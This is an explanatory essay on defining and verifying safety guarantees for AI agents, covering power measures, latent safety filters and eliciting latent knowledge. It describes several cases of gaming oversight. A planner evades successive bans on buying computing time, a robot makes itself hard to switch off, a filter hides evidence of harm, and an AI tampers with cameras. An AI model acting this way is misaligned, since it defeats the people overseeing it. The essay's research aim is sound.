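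The main problem with limiting a robot's power is that the measure of power depends on a distribution of reward functions. If those functions reward only being switched off, a switched-off robot has the greatest possible power. Under the uniform distribution, gaining a second bay raises the robot's power by 0.17, but going from a thousand bays to a million raises it by only 0.001. A limit on increases in power that let the robot gain a second bay would therefore also let it go from a thousand to a million. Designers could choose another distribution or rescale the measure, but the guarantee would then depend on that choice.

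### Whether one measure covers every resource

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists computation, information, energy, money, tools and human cooperation as resources that could help with many objectives. It adds that the value of each depends on the alternatives and on what it takes to get and use it, so more of a resource is not always better. Designers can at least measure money, energy and computation and cap each one separately, but combining them into a single quantity is much harder.

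Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that one option gives more power than another if it offers every gamble over outcomes that the other does, and more. An agent with an unknown goal is more likely than not to choose the option that gives more power. But most real choices involve a trade-off. If one plan gives an agent money and another gives it computing time, each may make possible some things that the other doesn't. Tarsney proves that agents with unknown goals would not tend to follow any ranking that covers every pair of options.

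Counting the options doesn't help either. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can either take a single gamble with a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C, or keep a choice between two other gambles. Both of those also have a 1/6 chance of C, but one has a 1/2 chance of B and the other has a 2/3 chance. An agent that prefers A to B takes the single gamble, and one that prefers B to A keeps the choice. Including the gamble with a 2/3 chance of B doesn't lead any more agents to keep the choice, because any agent that prefers it to the single gamble also prefers the other gamble in the pair to the single one.

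Tarsney finds the idea more useful for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost anything has more power than one that can't, whatever either wants.

Influence is the hardest resource to measure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* calls the distribution over reward functions the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems, and requires a measure that doesn't use such a distribution. The measure must be zero if the adviser's messages change nothing. If the person always complies, it must equal the power of an agent that acts directly. Such a measure is possible because the person being advised has a single utility function, but this makes what the person wants part of the set-up again.

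Other measures don't depend on what people want, and they give odd results. Empowerment, an older measure, is the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about future states. A worker locked in an office with a dimmer switch that has 1,024 settings has 10 bits of empowerment, while a worker who controls only which of four exits to leave by has 2 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* contrasts empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's measure, which concerns the ability to reach goals. The paper does not claim that either measure would be a safe objective by itself.

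Suppose the robot respects strict caps on money, energy and computing time. It can still learn every worker's habits, earn the night manager's trust, and arrange the shelves so that only it can find anything. After a few months, nobody can switch it off without losing a week of deliveries. The robot has become much more powerful without using any more money, energy or computing time.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

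Designers who notice such a gap can add another prohibition, but Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this may not work. If a planner rates plan X highest and its designers add a penalty that covers X, its new top-rated plan may be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty.

For example, the robot's planner gives 100 points to a plan to buy extra computing time to find better routes. The owners forbid purchases, so the planner chooses to rent the computers, for 99 points. After they forbid rentals, it signs up for ten free trials under different names, for 96. After they forbid that, it asks the trusting night manager to pay, for 94. The plan the owners had in mind, in which the robot uses only its own computer, scores 70. The planner will choose that plan only after the owners have forbidden every plan that scores higher.

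*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the planner picked the banned plan because that plan scored well, and a close variant probably scores well for the same reason. The variant may be just as dangerous.

This problem is worse for resource acquisition than for injury. Injury is usually a by-product of a short cut, so the next-best plan may well be harmless. But when a plan acquires computing time, that time is what raises its score, so every close variant acquires it too. The exact definition still matters for injury, because a predicate that covers only broken bones and bleeding does not rule out plans that cause concussion.

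### Broad predicates and their cost

The natural reply is to forbid far more than the danger. The owners could let the robot use only one charger, one computer and a fixed set of routes, and treat everything else as acquisition, instead of listing forbidden ways to acquire things. This rule forbids renting, free trials and requests to the manager, even though nobody thought of them. It over-approximates the predicate instead of the model, so including too much makes the robot less useful but not less safe.

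Such a rule can also refer to the robot's payments, network connections and motor commands, which engineers can read without finding anything in the learned model. But the rule limits only the robot's actions, not their consequences. A robot that may only speak true, preset sentences can still announce that aisle 3 is clear when doing so will send the manager away from the cold store.

Designers could keep several definitions of harm and forbid anything that counts as harm under any of them. Bengio and colleagues similarly propose keeping a probability distribution over interpretations of a safety rule written in ordinary language. In the two-drug example, however, allowing only options that harm nobody under any of the three defaults would forbid both drugs and also forbid withholding them. Allowing harm to up to 20 patients in 100 permits either drug and forbids withholding both, which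 is sensible, but it no longer favours the gentle drug.

The broad rule on resources also limits the robot's usefulness. The robot can't order a replacement for a worn brake, borrow a ladder or call an ambulance. Each exception makes it more useful but adds a boundary where the planner can look for loopholes. The owners of a warehouse could probably accept the strict rule, but an AI that has to protect the world from other AI systems may not be able to do its job without acquiring resources.

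### Which variables are compact enough to name

A variable is compact if people can define it without first describing what everyone wants or is entitled to expect.

| Variable | What someone has to supply | Compact? |
|---|---|---|
| Most people are alive at the end of the week | A count of living people | Yes |
| Money, energy and computing time used | A meter and a cap for each | Yes, but they miss influence |
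| Physical injury | A medical description, and a rule for unavoidable accidents | Mostly |
| Near-absolute power | The range of outcomes the agent could bring about | Yes in principle, but hard to compute |
| Manipulation and influence | Which ways of changing people's minds are legitimate | No |
| Harm in general | A causal model, utility functions and defaults | No |

Harm and power are both easier to define in extreme cases. The baseline matters a great deal when a doctor chooses between two drugs, but hardly at all when the question is whether most of humanity will die this week, because most people would live under almost any alternative. In that case, the baseline would matter only if other dangers made such a disaster likely anyway. This supports davidad's aim of guaranteeing survival and little else, since the predicates he needs depend least on disputed values.

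The verifier checks a plan's effects only over a limited period. If its predicate rules out only an extreme event, it will approve a plan that makes the disaster possible later, by winning people's trust or making the agent hard to replace. To rule out such plans, designers would need to constrain the agent's influence and people's dependence on it, which are much harder to define without drawing on human values.

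## Does the learned model contain the variables that matter?

The warehouse owners can define a broken ankle without settling any question about values, but they can't forbid the robot from causing one if its 512 numbers are the same for a worker with a broken ankle and a worker eating lunch. Roboticists have tested how often learned models lose such differences. They built safety devices that pick out one variable in a learned model and leave the rest uninterpreted.

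### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, call their device a latent safety filter. It adds two parts to the usual encoder and world model. A failure classifier ℓ(z), trained on camera images labelled safe or unsafe, gives a negative number if the latent state z shows that the failure has already happened. A safety value function then looks ahead:

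V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over the robot's possible actions. V(z) is the worst score the robot will get from now on if it does its best to stay safe. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

Suppose a robot arm is holding an open bag of sweets and ℓ is 0.8. A gentle pull leads to a state where V is 0.5, and a sharp pull leads to one where V is −0.3. V is now 0.5 because the arm can still choose the gentle pull. If a person or a program tells the arm to pull sharply, the filter substitutes its own safest action, even though no sweets have fallen yet, because −0.3 is below its threshold of slightly above zero. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) turns the same kind of value function into a filter that corrects actions smoothly instead of switching abruptly.

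This is partial identification in practice, and people only have to recognise a spill when they see one.

### Comparison with a filter that knows the true state

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated car that has to steer around a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. One filter received the car's true position and heading. The other received the heading and a camera image, which its encoder turned into 544 numbers. The filter with the true position had an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means no mistakes, and the camera-based filter scored 0.984. From 250 starting points where a collision was avoidable, the filter with the true position kept the car safe 246 times and the camera-based filter 240 times. So when the camera shows everything that matters, a filter that uses a learned model can do almost as well as one given the true state.

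A world model was then trained only on drives in which the car went straight or turned left. The resulting filter treated failure as unavoidable whenever the car could escape only by turning right. This error was overly cautious because the model was missing an escape route, whereas a missing hazard would make the filter treat some dangerous states as safe.

The filter also worked on failures that are hard to specify. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. Over 50 attempts, a red block fell 20 per cent of the time with the filter, compared with 36 per cent without it. In one recorded sequence, the filter flagged the danger at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier alone registered a failure only at step 28. When a real arm picked up an open bag of Skittles using a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations, the filter reduced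 the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 per cent.

These improvements are useful, but a 20 per cent failure rate is far from a guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed filter would ensure only that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

A filter can let the user choose which failure to avoid, instead of being built for one chosen in advance. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user shows the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid, and the filter keeps the latent state sufficiently different from the picture's. With 50 different pictures in the car task, its F1 score was 0.971, close to the 0.980 of a filter built for a single obstacle. In a test where a real robot arm swept chocolates around a table, it recognised a forbidden region between two regions that had specialised filters, but none of the specialised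 filters recognised it.

The warehouse owners could use such a filter to forbid a blocked fire exit by showing the robot a photograph of one. But Agrawal and colleagues assume that the world model was trained on the forbidden image. They also had to train an extra network, using labels for object positions, to identify which states are alike in the relevant way. Without this network, the filter classified 48 per cent of the unsafe states in the car task as safe, and adding it reduced that to 8 per cent. A photograph also doesn't help if the harm isn't visible, as with spoiled vaccines.

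### A pan whose temperature the camera doesn't show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested what happens when the camera misses the variable that matters. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A colour image shows melting, which is only loosely related to temperature, while an infrared image shows the temperature directly. Colour images alone therefore don't reveal whether the robot is currently violating the constraint, a problem the paper calls an estimation gap.

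Researchers trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the filter with only colour images failed to lift it in 85 per cent of its trials.

To measure the gap, they estimated what fraction of the uncertainty about the safe-or-unsafe label an image removes. This quantity, normalised mutual information, ranges from 0, when the image reveals nothing about the label, to 1, when it determines the label. Colour images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801. The gap in accuracy was much smaller, at 87 per cent for colour images and 97 per cent for infrared. Accuracy can understate the gap because, if only one image in ten is unsafe, a classifier that calls every image safe is already right 90 per cent of the time.

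A third world model received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image during training.

| | Colour only | Colour and infrared | Colour, with infrared in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the filter lifted the pan | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.221 | 0.853 | 0.15 |
| F1 score for predictions 16 steps ahead | 0.899 | 0.986 | 0.943 |
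| Infrared brightness at intervention (limit 0.75) | 0.59 ± 0.30 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

Infrared training couldn't add information to the colour images, but it restored lifting to 100 per cent, probably by teaching the model what lifting does. The colour-only model often predicted that the wax would overheat even if the arm lifted the pan, so its filter could detect danger without having learned that lifting would end it. The third filter had learned to lift the pan but not when to do it, and it intervened earlier than the filter with infrared and at much more variable temperatures.

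In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up while it is on a hot plate, but colour images don't show that it has burnt until it leaves. The colour-only filter kept the vehicle on the plate because leaving would have produced an image labelled as a failure. It had learned to avoid evidence of overheating instead of overheating itself. Similarly, a warehouse robot trained on camera images could learn to keep injured workers out of view.

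Kim and colleagues could measure the gap because they already knew that temperature mattered and had an infrared camera to label the data. They acknowledge that such gaps are harder to identify in complex environments. If nobody has thought of a variable, there are no labels for testing whether the model contains it.

### A bottle that may be full

In the second task, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A colour image shows a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, because the model can recognise the failure but can't reliably foresee it. A touch sensor on the robot's finger supplied the missing information.

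In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20 per cent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model that also used touch made this mistake once. The mutual information measure had not revealed the problem, since colour images scored 0.962. The two models' overall F1 scores for predictions 16 steps ahead were also close, at 0.988 and 0.991. The difference was clear only in the cases where the models disagreed.

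Kim and colleagues addressed this gap by recalibrating the filter without changing the model. They used the spill probabilities that each model had assigned to 50 movements that caused spills to set a threshold at which the filter would accept about 12 per cent of such movements. The filter could then allow any movement with a predicted risk below 24 per cent when the model had touch data, but only below 2 per cent when it had colour images alone.

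Both filters then let the robot spill rice in 14 per cent of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, which can't spill anything, the image-only filter let the robot pour only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the filter with touch. The image-only filter treated nearly every bottle as full, so, as with over-approximation, it blocked most harmless pours.

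The statistical guarantee also requires the new movements to resemble those used for calibration, so it doesn't cover a planner that favours movements whose risk the model underestimates.

### When the encoder discards what the camera recorded

A variable can also be visible in the image but missing from the latent state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) placed a block at random in a small maze where a planner steers a ball. The block was visible to the camera. To test whether the latent state captured it too, they made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter that used the planner's latent state failed to distinguish the scenes in every pair, refusing the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowing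 it in both scenes of the other 116.

They compared this design with two others. One added the safety labels to the world model's training. The other left the world model alone and trained a separate encoder, which output just 20 numbers, on the safety labels. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2 per cent of hazardous actions.

| What the filter reads | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
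|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent state | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| A latent state trained with safety labels | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate safety encoder | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The first filter met its 2 per cent target overall but accepted 15.3 per cent of the hazards caused by the block. This was possible because most of the hazards were walls, which never moved. The same problem can arise with any guarantee stated as an average. If 99 per cent of a warehouse's hazards are collisions and 1 per cent are gas leaks, a filter that misses every gas leak can still stay under a 2 per cent limit.

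Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* how training can lose a variable that matters. They study the kind of world model that LeCun advocates, which is usually trained to predict the next latent state and to keep latent states spread out so that the encoder can't map every image to the same numbers. They prove that, in some linear systems, an encoder can do both perfectly while discarding every unstable mode. An unstable mode is a direction in which small disturbances grow, such as the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart.

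Their remedy is to train the model to infer which actions led from one latent state to another. If it does this exactly, the encoder keeps every direction that the robot's actions can reach within the training horizon. But the maze's world model was trained this way and still lost the block, which no action can move. The same could happen to anything else that a robot should avoid but can't move.

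*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that a guarantee can still hold when the model discards a variable, depending on how that variable behaves. Suppose batteries on a pallet become dangerous above 60°C, and the robot's latent state includes the room's temperature but not how much hotter the batteries are. If the batteries lose half of this excess heat each minute and gain at most 5 degrees, an excess that starts below 10 degrees stays below 10 degrees. Keeping the room below 50°C then keeps the batteries below 60°C.

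If the excess doubles every minute instead, a tenth of a degree becomes 102 degrees in ten minutes, and no limit on the room's temperature helps. In the worst case, the latent state carries no information about the hidden variable, which grows by itself and makes the system less safe without limit. The paper constructs such a system, in which the model predicts its own latent state perfectly and always indicates safety while the real state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that reads only the latent states and the actions can detect the problem.

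### When the model is confidently wrong

Hansen and Wang point out in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) that a world model's output can look plausible but no longer match reality, and that the error can start in the encoder or in the prediction step. So even if the encoder keeps the right variable, the model may predict it wrongly. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy guard against such errors in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) by treating the model's uncertainty as a hazard, so that the robot avoids situations unlike those in the model's training data.

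Relying on the model's uncertainty works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The uncertainty signal comes from disagreement among several predictors. They all made much the same mistake, so disagreement stayed low until the car hit the obstacle.

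Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes next. As the errors grow, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. It steered the car clear, but it can react only once errors appear, and Cao and Bansal say it gives no formal safety guarantee. It also can't help with a variable that doesn't affect the latent state, since the prediction error can then be exactly zero.

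### A certificate that allows for a hidden variable

All these filters need a model that predicts safety well. In *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, Jing and Nakahira (2025) ask whether a robot can stay safe when a hidden variable makes its training data misleading, as the unrecorded footsteps did in aisle 3.

In one of their examples, adapted to the warehouse, the floor is wet half the time. Driving fast is always safe on a dry floor but safe only one time in ten on a wet one, and human drivers go fast only when the floor is dry. Fast driving is therefore 100 per cent safe in the logs, but for a robot that can't detect the water, it is safe only 55 per cent of the time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1).

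The certificate depends on two main assumptions. The first is that, given what the robot observes now, the hidden variable does not depend on anything that happened earlier. The second is that the observed state is enough to tell whether the system is safe at that moment. The warehouse robot may be unable to observe the wet floor, but it must be able to observe a collision.

The robot also needs an unbiased estimate of how safe each action is, which depends on a further assumption. Jing and Nakahira's example method requires an observed mediator, a variable through which the action has its whole effect. Suppose the logs record both the driver's pedal input and the vehicle's actual speed, and one time in ten the pedal malfunctions and produces the opposite of the requested speed. Drivers request high speed on dry floors and low speed on wet ones, and low speed is always safe.

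Among the trips that were actually fast, all those where the driver requested high speed were safe, compared with one in ten of those where the driver requested low speed. Drivers make each request half the time, so setting the speed high, whatever the request, would be safe 55 per cent of the time. Low speed is always safe. A request for high speed produces it nine times in ten, so the request is safe with probability 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 1, or 59.5 per cent. This is the right answer, and calculating it doesn't require a record of whether the floor was wet. But the calculation fails if wetness also changes the recorded speed, or if the pedal affects safety other than through speed.

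The certificate itself is simple. Choose a reference policy π, and let Q(x, u) be the probability of staying safe until the end of the task if the robot takes action u in observed state x and then follows π. The robot may take u only if

Q(x, u) ≥ the average of Q(x, u′) over the actions u′ that π might choose.

For example, if π chooses evenly among three actions with safety probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the average is 0.85, and the robot may take either of the first two because they are at least as safe as the average. Some action always passes this test, because the safest one can't be below the average. Jing and Nakahira prove that if π starts with more than a 1 − ε chance of staying safe, and every action taken passes the test, that level of long-term safety lasts for the whole task.

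Jing and Nakahira simulated a vehicle on a road whose hidden slipperiness weakens the brakes. The vehicle had to obey a changing speed limit for ten steps, and the target was an 80 per cent chance of long-term safety. In 100 simulations of 100 drives each, the certificate met the target. A standard method that relied on the logged statistics didn't, even though its actions satisfied its own safety condition. However, Jing and Nakahira gave their controller an unbiased Q, so the simulation tests the certificate but not the harder task of estimating Q from the logs.

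The result supports the view that a guarantee is possible without identifying every variable. But its assumptions exclude both of Kim and colleagues' tasks if the robot has only colour images. In the wax task, the images don't show whether the wax is too hot. In the rice task, they show a spill, but the hidden variable is whether the bottle is full, which depends on whether it was full a moment ago. Many hazards persist in this way, such as a shelf that stays loose until somebody fixes it.

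### From kitchen robots to general agents

Sensor limits apply to systems of any size. The rice experiment used a vision encoder pretrained on a large collection of images, and it couldn't distinguish a full opaque bottle from an empty one. A general agent that reads only company accounts and messages can't detect that a town's water is contaminated unless something in those records depends on the contamination.

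Scale may change what encoders discard. The robots' world models learned from between 180 and about 4,000 recorded trajectories, mostly of one task. A model trained on text and video from around the world is probably far more likely to represent injury, because people film it and write about it. The maze result therefore isn't good evidence that large models lose such variables. But Toso and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on a shortage of data, so more data alone can't guarantee that a model keeps them.

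Labels like these probably won't be available for the most serious harms. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 demonstrations of spilled sweets, but nobody can record 150 examples of humanity losing control of an AI, and no sensor detects manipulation of people the way an infrared camera detects heat. The filters also need a safe fallback, such as braking or lifting the pan, and an AI that runs a power grid may have no single action that is safe in every situation. A filter that misses 2 per cent of hazards would be far too unreliable for an agent that faces hundreds of them.

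The separate safety encoder is the most encouraging result for people who want to identify only a few variables. It recovered the block from the camera image without any change to the planner's model. But it uses the current image to check only the next action. It can't check later steps of a plan, because there are no future images to encode and the world model's predicted states don't contain the block. A guarantee about long plans requires a world model that contains the variable, and someone still has to identify it there.

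## Can a few variables be located without translating the rest?

Even if the robot's 512 numbers contain everything that matters, the owners still have to work out how these numbers represent injury, check that they are right, and do both again whenever the model changes. Partial identification is a realistic aim if they can do this for one variable at a time, but it amounts to a full translation if finding one variable requires mapping all the others.

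### Why prediction does not fix the variables

Take two variables in the warehouse, the load on a shelf, x, and the temperature of the room, y. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that they are independent, equally predictable and normally distributed (the bell curve, also called a Gaussian). Another model could store these two numbers instead:

a = (x + y)/√2, b = (y − x)/√2.

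This turns the axes by 45 degrees. Like x and y, the new numbers a and b are independent, equally predictable and normally distributed. Anyone can calculate either pair from the other, so the two models predict the camera images equally well. Suppose the shelf may collapse when x exceeds 2, and the owners mistake a for the load. When x is 2.5 and y is −0.5, a is only 1.4, so they see no danger. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) point out in *DSReg* that no test of how the learned numbers are distributed can detect such a rotation.

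Mixtures can also be nonlinear. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two scenes. The variable of interest is 2 in both, while another variable is 1 in the first scene and 2 in the second. A model that stores the variable of interest plus the square of the other variable records 3 for the first scene and 6 for the second, although the variable of interest has not changed. The model has lost no information, because anyone who also has the other variable can subtract its square to recover the variable of interest.

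Some kinds of training rule out curved mixtures. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses a version of the JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), the kind of world model LeCun advocates. Its training pulls together the latent states of related images, such as nearby video frames, while keeping the states normally distributed overall. If a variable has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, its square has a correlation of only 0.81, so a model that stores squares scores worse. Klindt and colleagues prove that when the true variables are independent and normally distributed, the best possible model stores a rotation of them. In the class of worlds they consider, no other distribution gives this guarantee.

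That premise excludes many safety variables, such as whether someone is injured, which is a rare yes-or-no event. Klindt and colleagues also trained a model on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, a linear readout recovered up to 95 per cent of the angles' variation. With images from ordinary goal-directed movement, the true angles never explained more than half of the variation in the learned numbers. When the paired images were one frame apart, a linear readout recovered 71 per cent of the first joint's variation and none of the second's, so a readout can work well for one variable and fail for another in the same model. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) adds that the normal-distribution result does not extend to some variables, such as directions and rotations, which wrap around.

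A safety predicate needs more than a perfect rotation of the true variables. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with the rotated numbers produces the same plans as planning with the true variables, but only for costs that stay the same under every rotation. A limit on one shelf's load does not stay the same, so somebody has to find which direction in the rotated numbers corresponds to that load.

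A short list helps because it leaves far fewer unknowns to solve for. A rotation of 512 numbers has 130,816 degrees of freedom, while one direction has 511 and three directions at right angles have 1,530. If the model stores a rotation of the truth, the owners could weigh the shelf in 512 sufficiently different scenes and solve for the direction that represents its weight, without knowing what any other direction means.

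Checking the result is harder. Klindt and colleagues bound the total squared error across all the variables by

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

Here ρ is the correlation from one frame to the next, δ is how far the training loss is above its minimum, and ε is how far the learned numbers are from being uncorrelated with equal variance. If ρ is 0.9, δ is 0.018 and ε is zero, the bound is 0.11. All of that could fall on the shelf's load, where it would be 11 per cent of the variance, although it would be negligible if spread over 512 variables. The bound also averages over ordinary scenes, not over those a planner selects.

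### Recovering a chosen block

The owners can't weigh an injury, so they need another source of information. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues showed in 2021 that pairs of images can provide it. The two images in a pair share some content but may differ in everything else, as when software crops and recolours a photograph. A model that learns to give both images the same numbers, while keeping as much information as it can, recovers the shared content as a block. The variables inside the block may stay mixed with one another, and nobody has to interpret anything outside it. In 2024 Dingling Yao and colleagues extended this approach to several sensors that each observe only part of the world. The block is then the content that the sensors' observations share.

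Hua and colleagues apply the idea to JEPAs. They start with a model that stores a rotation of the true variables, reserve some of its numbers for the shared content, and rotate the axes until those numbers match within every pair. They prove that the reserved numbers then depend only on the shared variables, provided that every other direction varies within at least some pairs. In a synthetic test, the method reduced a measure of leakage into the reserved numbers from 0.33 to 0.003, while shuffling the pairs raised it to 1.06. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a cube, a policy that used only the reserved numbers succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time after the camera moved, compared with 25 per cent for a policy that used the ordinary JEPA's numbers.

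The warehouse owners could hire actors and stage pairs of scenes in which the same worker is hurt but the lighting, the pallets and the other workers differ. But if a first-aider in a green vest attends every staged injury, the vest never varies within a pair, and the method treats it as part of the injury. Adding a few pairs in which the vest varies may not be enough. Hua and colleagues show that leakage is at most √(ε/μ), where ε is now the average squared disagreement within pairs, and μ is the amount of variation in the least varied direction. With an ε of 0.0001 and a μ of 0.01, leakage is at most 0.1. If vests vary so rarely that μ is also 0.0001, the bound is 1, and a single reserved number could track only vests. The owners therefore don't have to name the other variables, but they need pairs in which each one changes.

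Zheng and colleagues use no pairs or labels, and instead look at which sensor readings each variable affects. Suppose the shelf's load affects three sensors and the temperature affects two others, which makes five links. If the model stores the rotated numbers a and b, each affects all five sensors, which makes ten. The method therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest links. If it starts from a rotation of the true variables, it recovers each one separately as long as no two affect exactly the same readings and their effects don't cancel out. Zheng and colleagues think the real world might never produce two variables with identical effects. Camera images may be an exception, because a worker and a pallet that can each be anywhere in view will both affect every pixel at some time. So far they have tested the method only on simulated or rendered data.

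Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, use the robot's own actions to separate the variables. The actions must change how each variable develops in sufficiently different ways. For d variables, their theorem requires 2d + 1 such actions, or 1,025 for the warehouse robot. In simulations, the average correlation between the learned and true variables was 0.86 with five action settings and 0.96 with fifty. It fell to 0.53 when Liu and colleagues removed many of the observed coordinates, because the theorem also requires observations that lose no information. Their results also show why an accurate readout is weak evidence that a model stores variables separately. On one visual task, a nonlinear readout of a standard JEPA recovered 98.9 per cent of the variation in the true state, but the average correlation between the JEPA's individual numbers and the true variables was only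 0.485.

| Extra information | What it recovers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond prediction (Klindt and colleagues) | All variables, up to a rotation | Independent, normally distributed variables |
| Measurements of one variable | That variable | A model that stores a rotation of the truth, and a reliable instrument |
| Matched pairs (Hua and colleagues) | A chosen block, mixed inside | A rotation of the truth, and pairs that vary every other direction |
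| Which readings each variable affects (Zheng and colleagues) | Every variable, unnamed | A rotation of the truth, and no two variables with identical effects |
| Known actions (Liu and colleagues) | Every variable, unnamed and possibly rescaled | Observations that lose nothing, and enough different actions |

Separating the variables without naming them would still help the owners a great deal, because they could examine 512 numbers one by one instead of searching every possible mixture. But the method based on actions is badly suited to dangerous variables. Separating injury from everything else would require data on actions that affect injuries in many different ways, and nobody should collect such data on real workers.

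### What a probe learns from labels

People can recognise a broken ankle, so the obvious method is to have them label recorded scenes and then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the latent state. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why the probe may learn what a person would believe instead of what is true. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor computes what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planner chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video then looks fine, but the predictor had to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere to predict it.

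If people label only the scenes they fully understand, two very different probes fit the labels equally well. A "direct translator" computes the answer from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude.

Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose 10,000 labelled warehouse scenes include 300 injuries, and the labellers miss 20 because a pallet blocks the view. A probe that tracks injuries agrees with 99.8 per cent of the labels, while a probe that tracks the labellers' opinions agrees with all of them. The planner can satisfy the second probe by leaving an injured worker behind a pallet, much as the colour-only filter kept the simulated vehicle on its hot plate.

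Christiano and colleagues propose training methods that might fix this, then try to construct a case that defeats each one. In one method, the person operating the vault tries to fool other people and then labels the result. Suppose humans could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera, and the operator exploits one that viewers don't think to check. A probe that predicts the viewers' answer now gets the label wrong. But a probe that checks for all 100 weaknesses gets it right, even though it still infers the answer from the video using human concepts, so it will miss any tampering that no human would have thought of. Giving the labellers AI assistants, or having them adopt whatever ideas best predict the video, leads to similar counterexamples.

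Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data is not enough, so training must favour the direct translator in some other way. Preferring simple probes may not work, because translating a very large predictor could be more complicated than imitating a person. But they reject a method if it fails in any plausible case, so their argument does not show how often real training would produce a human simulator.

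In 2023 Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built four text datasets to test methods on a closely related problem. In some cases every measurement indicates success, and a method has to tell whether the success is real or the measurements were tampered with. Their best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left clear room for improvement.

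The diamond problem involves only one variable, whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues consider only plain questions like this, with definite answers, and suggest that answering even the narrowest of them may be enough to define an acceptable objective for a very powerful AI. This agrees with the view that a guarantee needs only a few variables. But on this account, most of the difficulty is in locating the first variable, and a training method that reliably produced a direct translator for one question would probably work for many others.

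### Extending a concept beyond the easy cases

Some alignment researchers have argued that a finite set of easy cases can't safely settle a concept for all cases. They consider a method that trains a classifier on scenes people can label. The classifier never outputs "nobody is injured" when somebody is, and it correctly outputs "nobody is injured" for at least one scene that people could not have labelled. The method's users can add that scene to the labelled ones and run the method again. If the method always finds one more scene, the classifiers could eventually cover every case, including cases so strange that people would first have to rethink what they mean by injury.

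How people rethink a concept depends on what they want it for. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event had divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed when a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. They could sensibly have classified this pilot in more than one way, and they chose according to their goals. Labels on easy cases contain no information about such goals, so it is hard to see how a classifier trained on those labels could have learned them. The researchers suspect that no method can meet both requirements, but they have not proved it.

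In the online discussion of this argument, several people replied that a safe classifier can answer "no" whenever it is unsure. The planner then uses only plans that clearly leave everyone unharmed, and nobody has to decide about the strange cases. Another commenter noted that the method could keep finding new cases for ever without covering them all. A text classifier, for example, might learn to ignore one space at the end of a document, then two, then three, and never learn anything else. Repeating the method also can't add information. If two concepts agree on every easy case but disagree on a new one, a safe classifier must answer "no" to the new one. Mistakes also build up, so if each round has a 0.1 per cent chance of adding a wrong label, the chance that 1,000 rounds add none is only 37 per cent.

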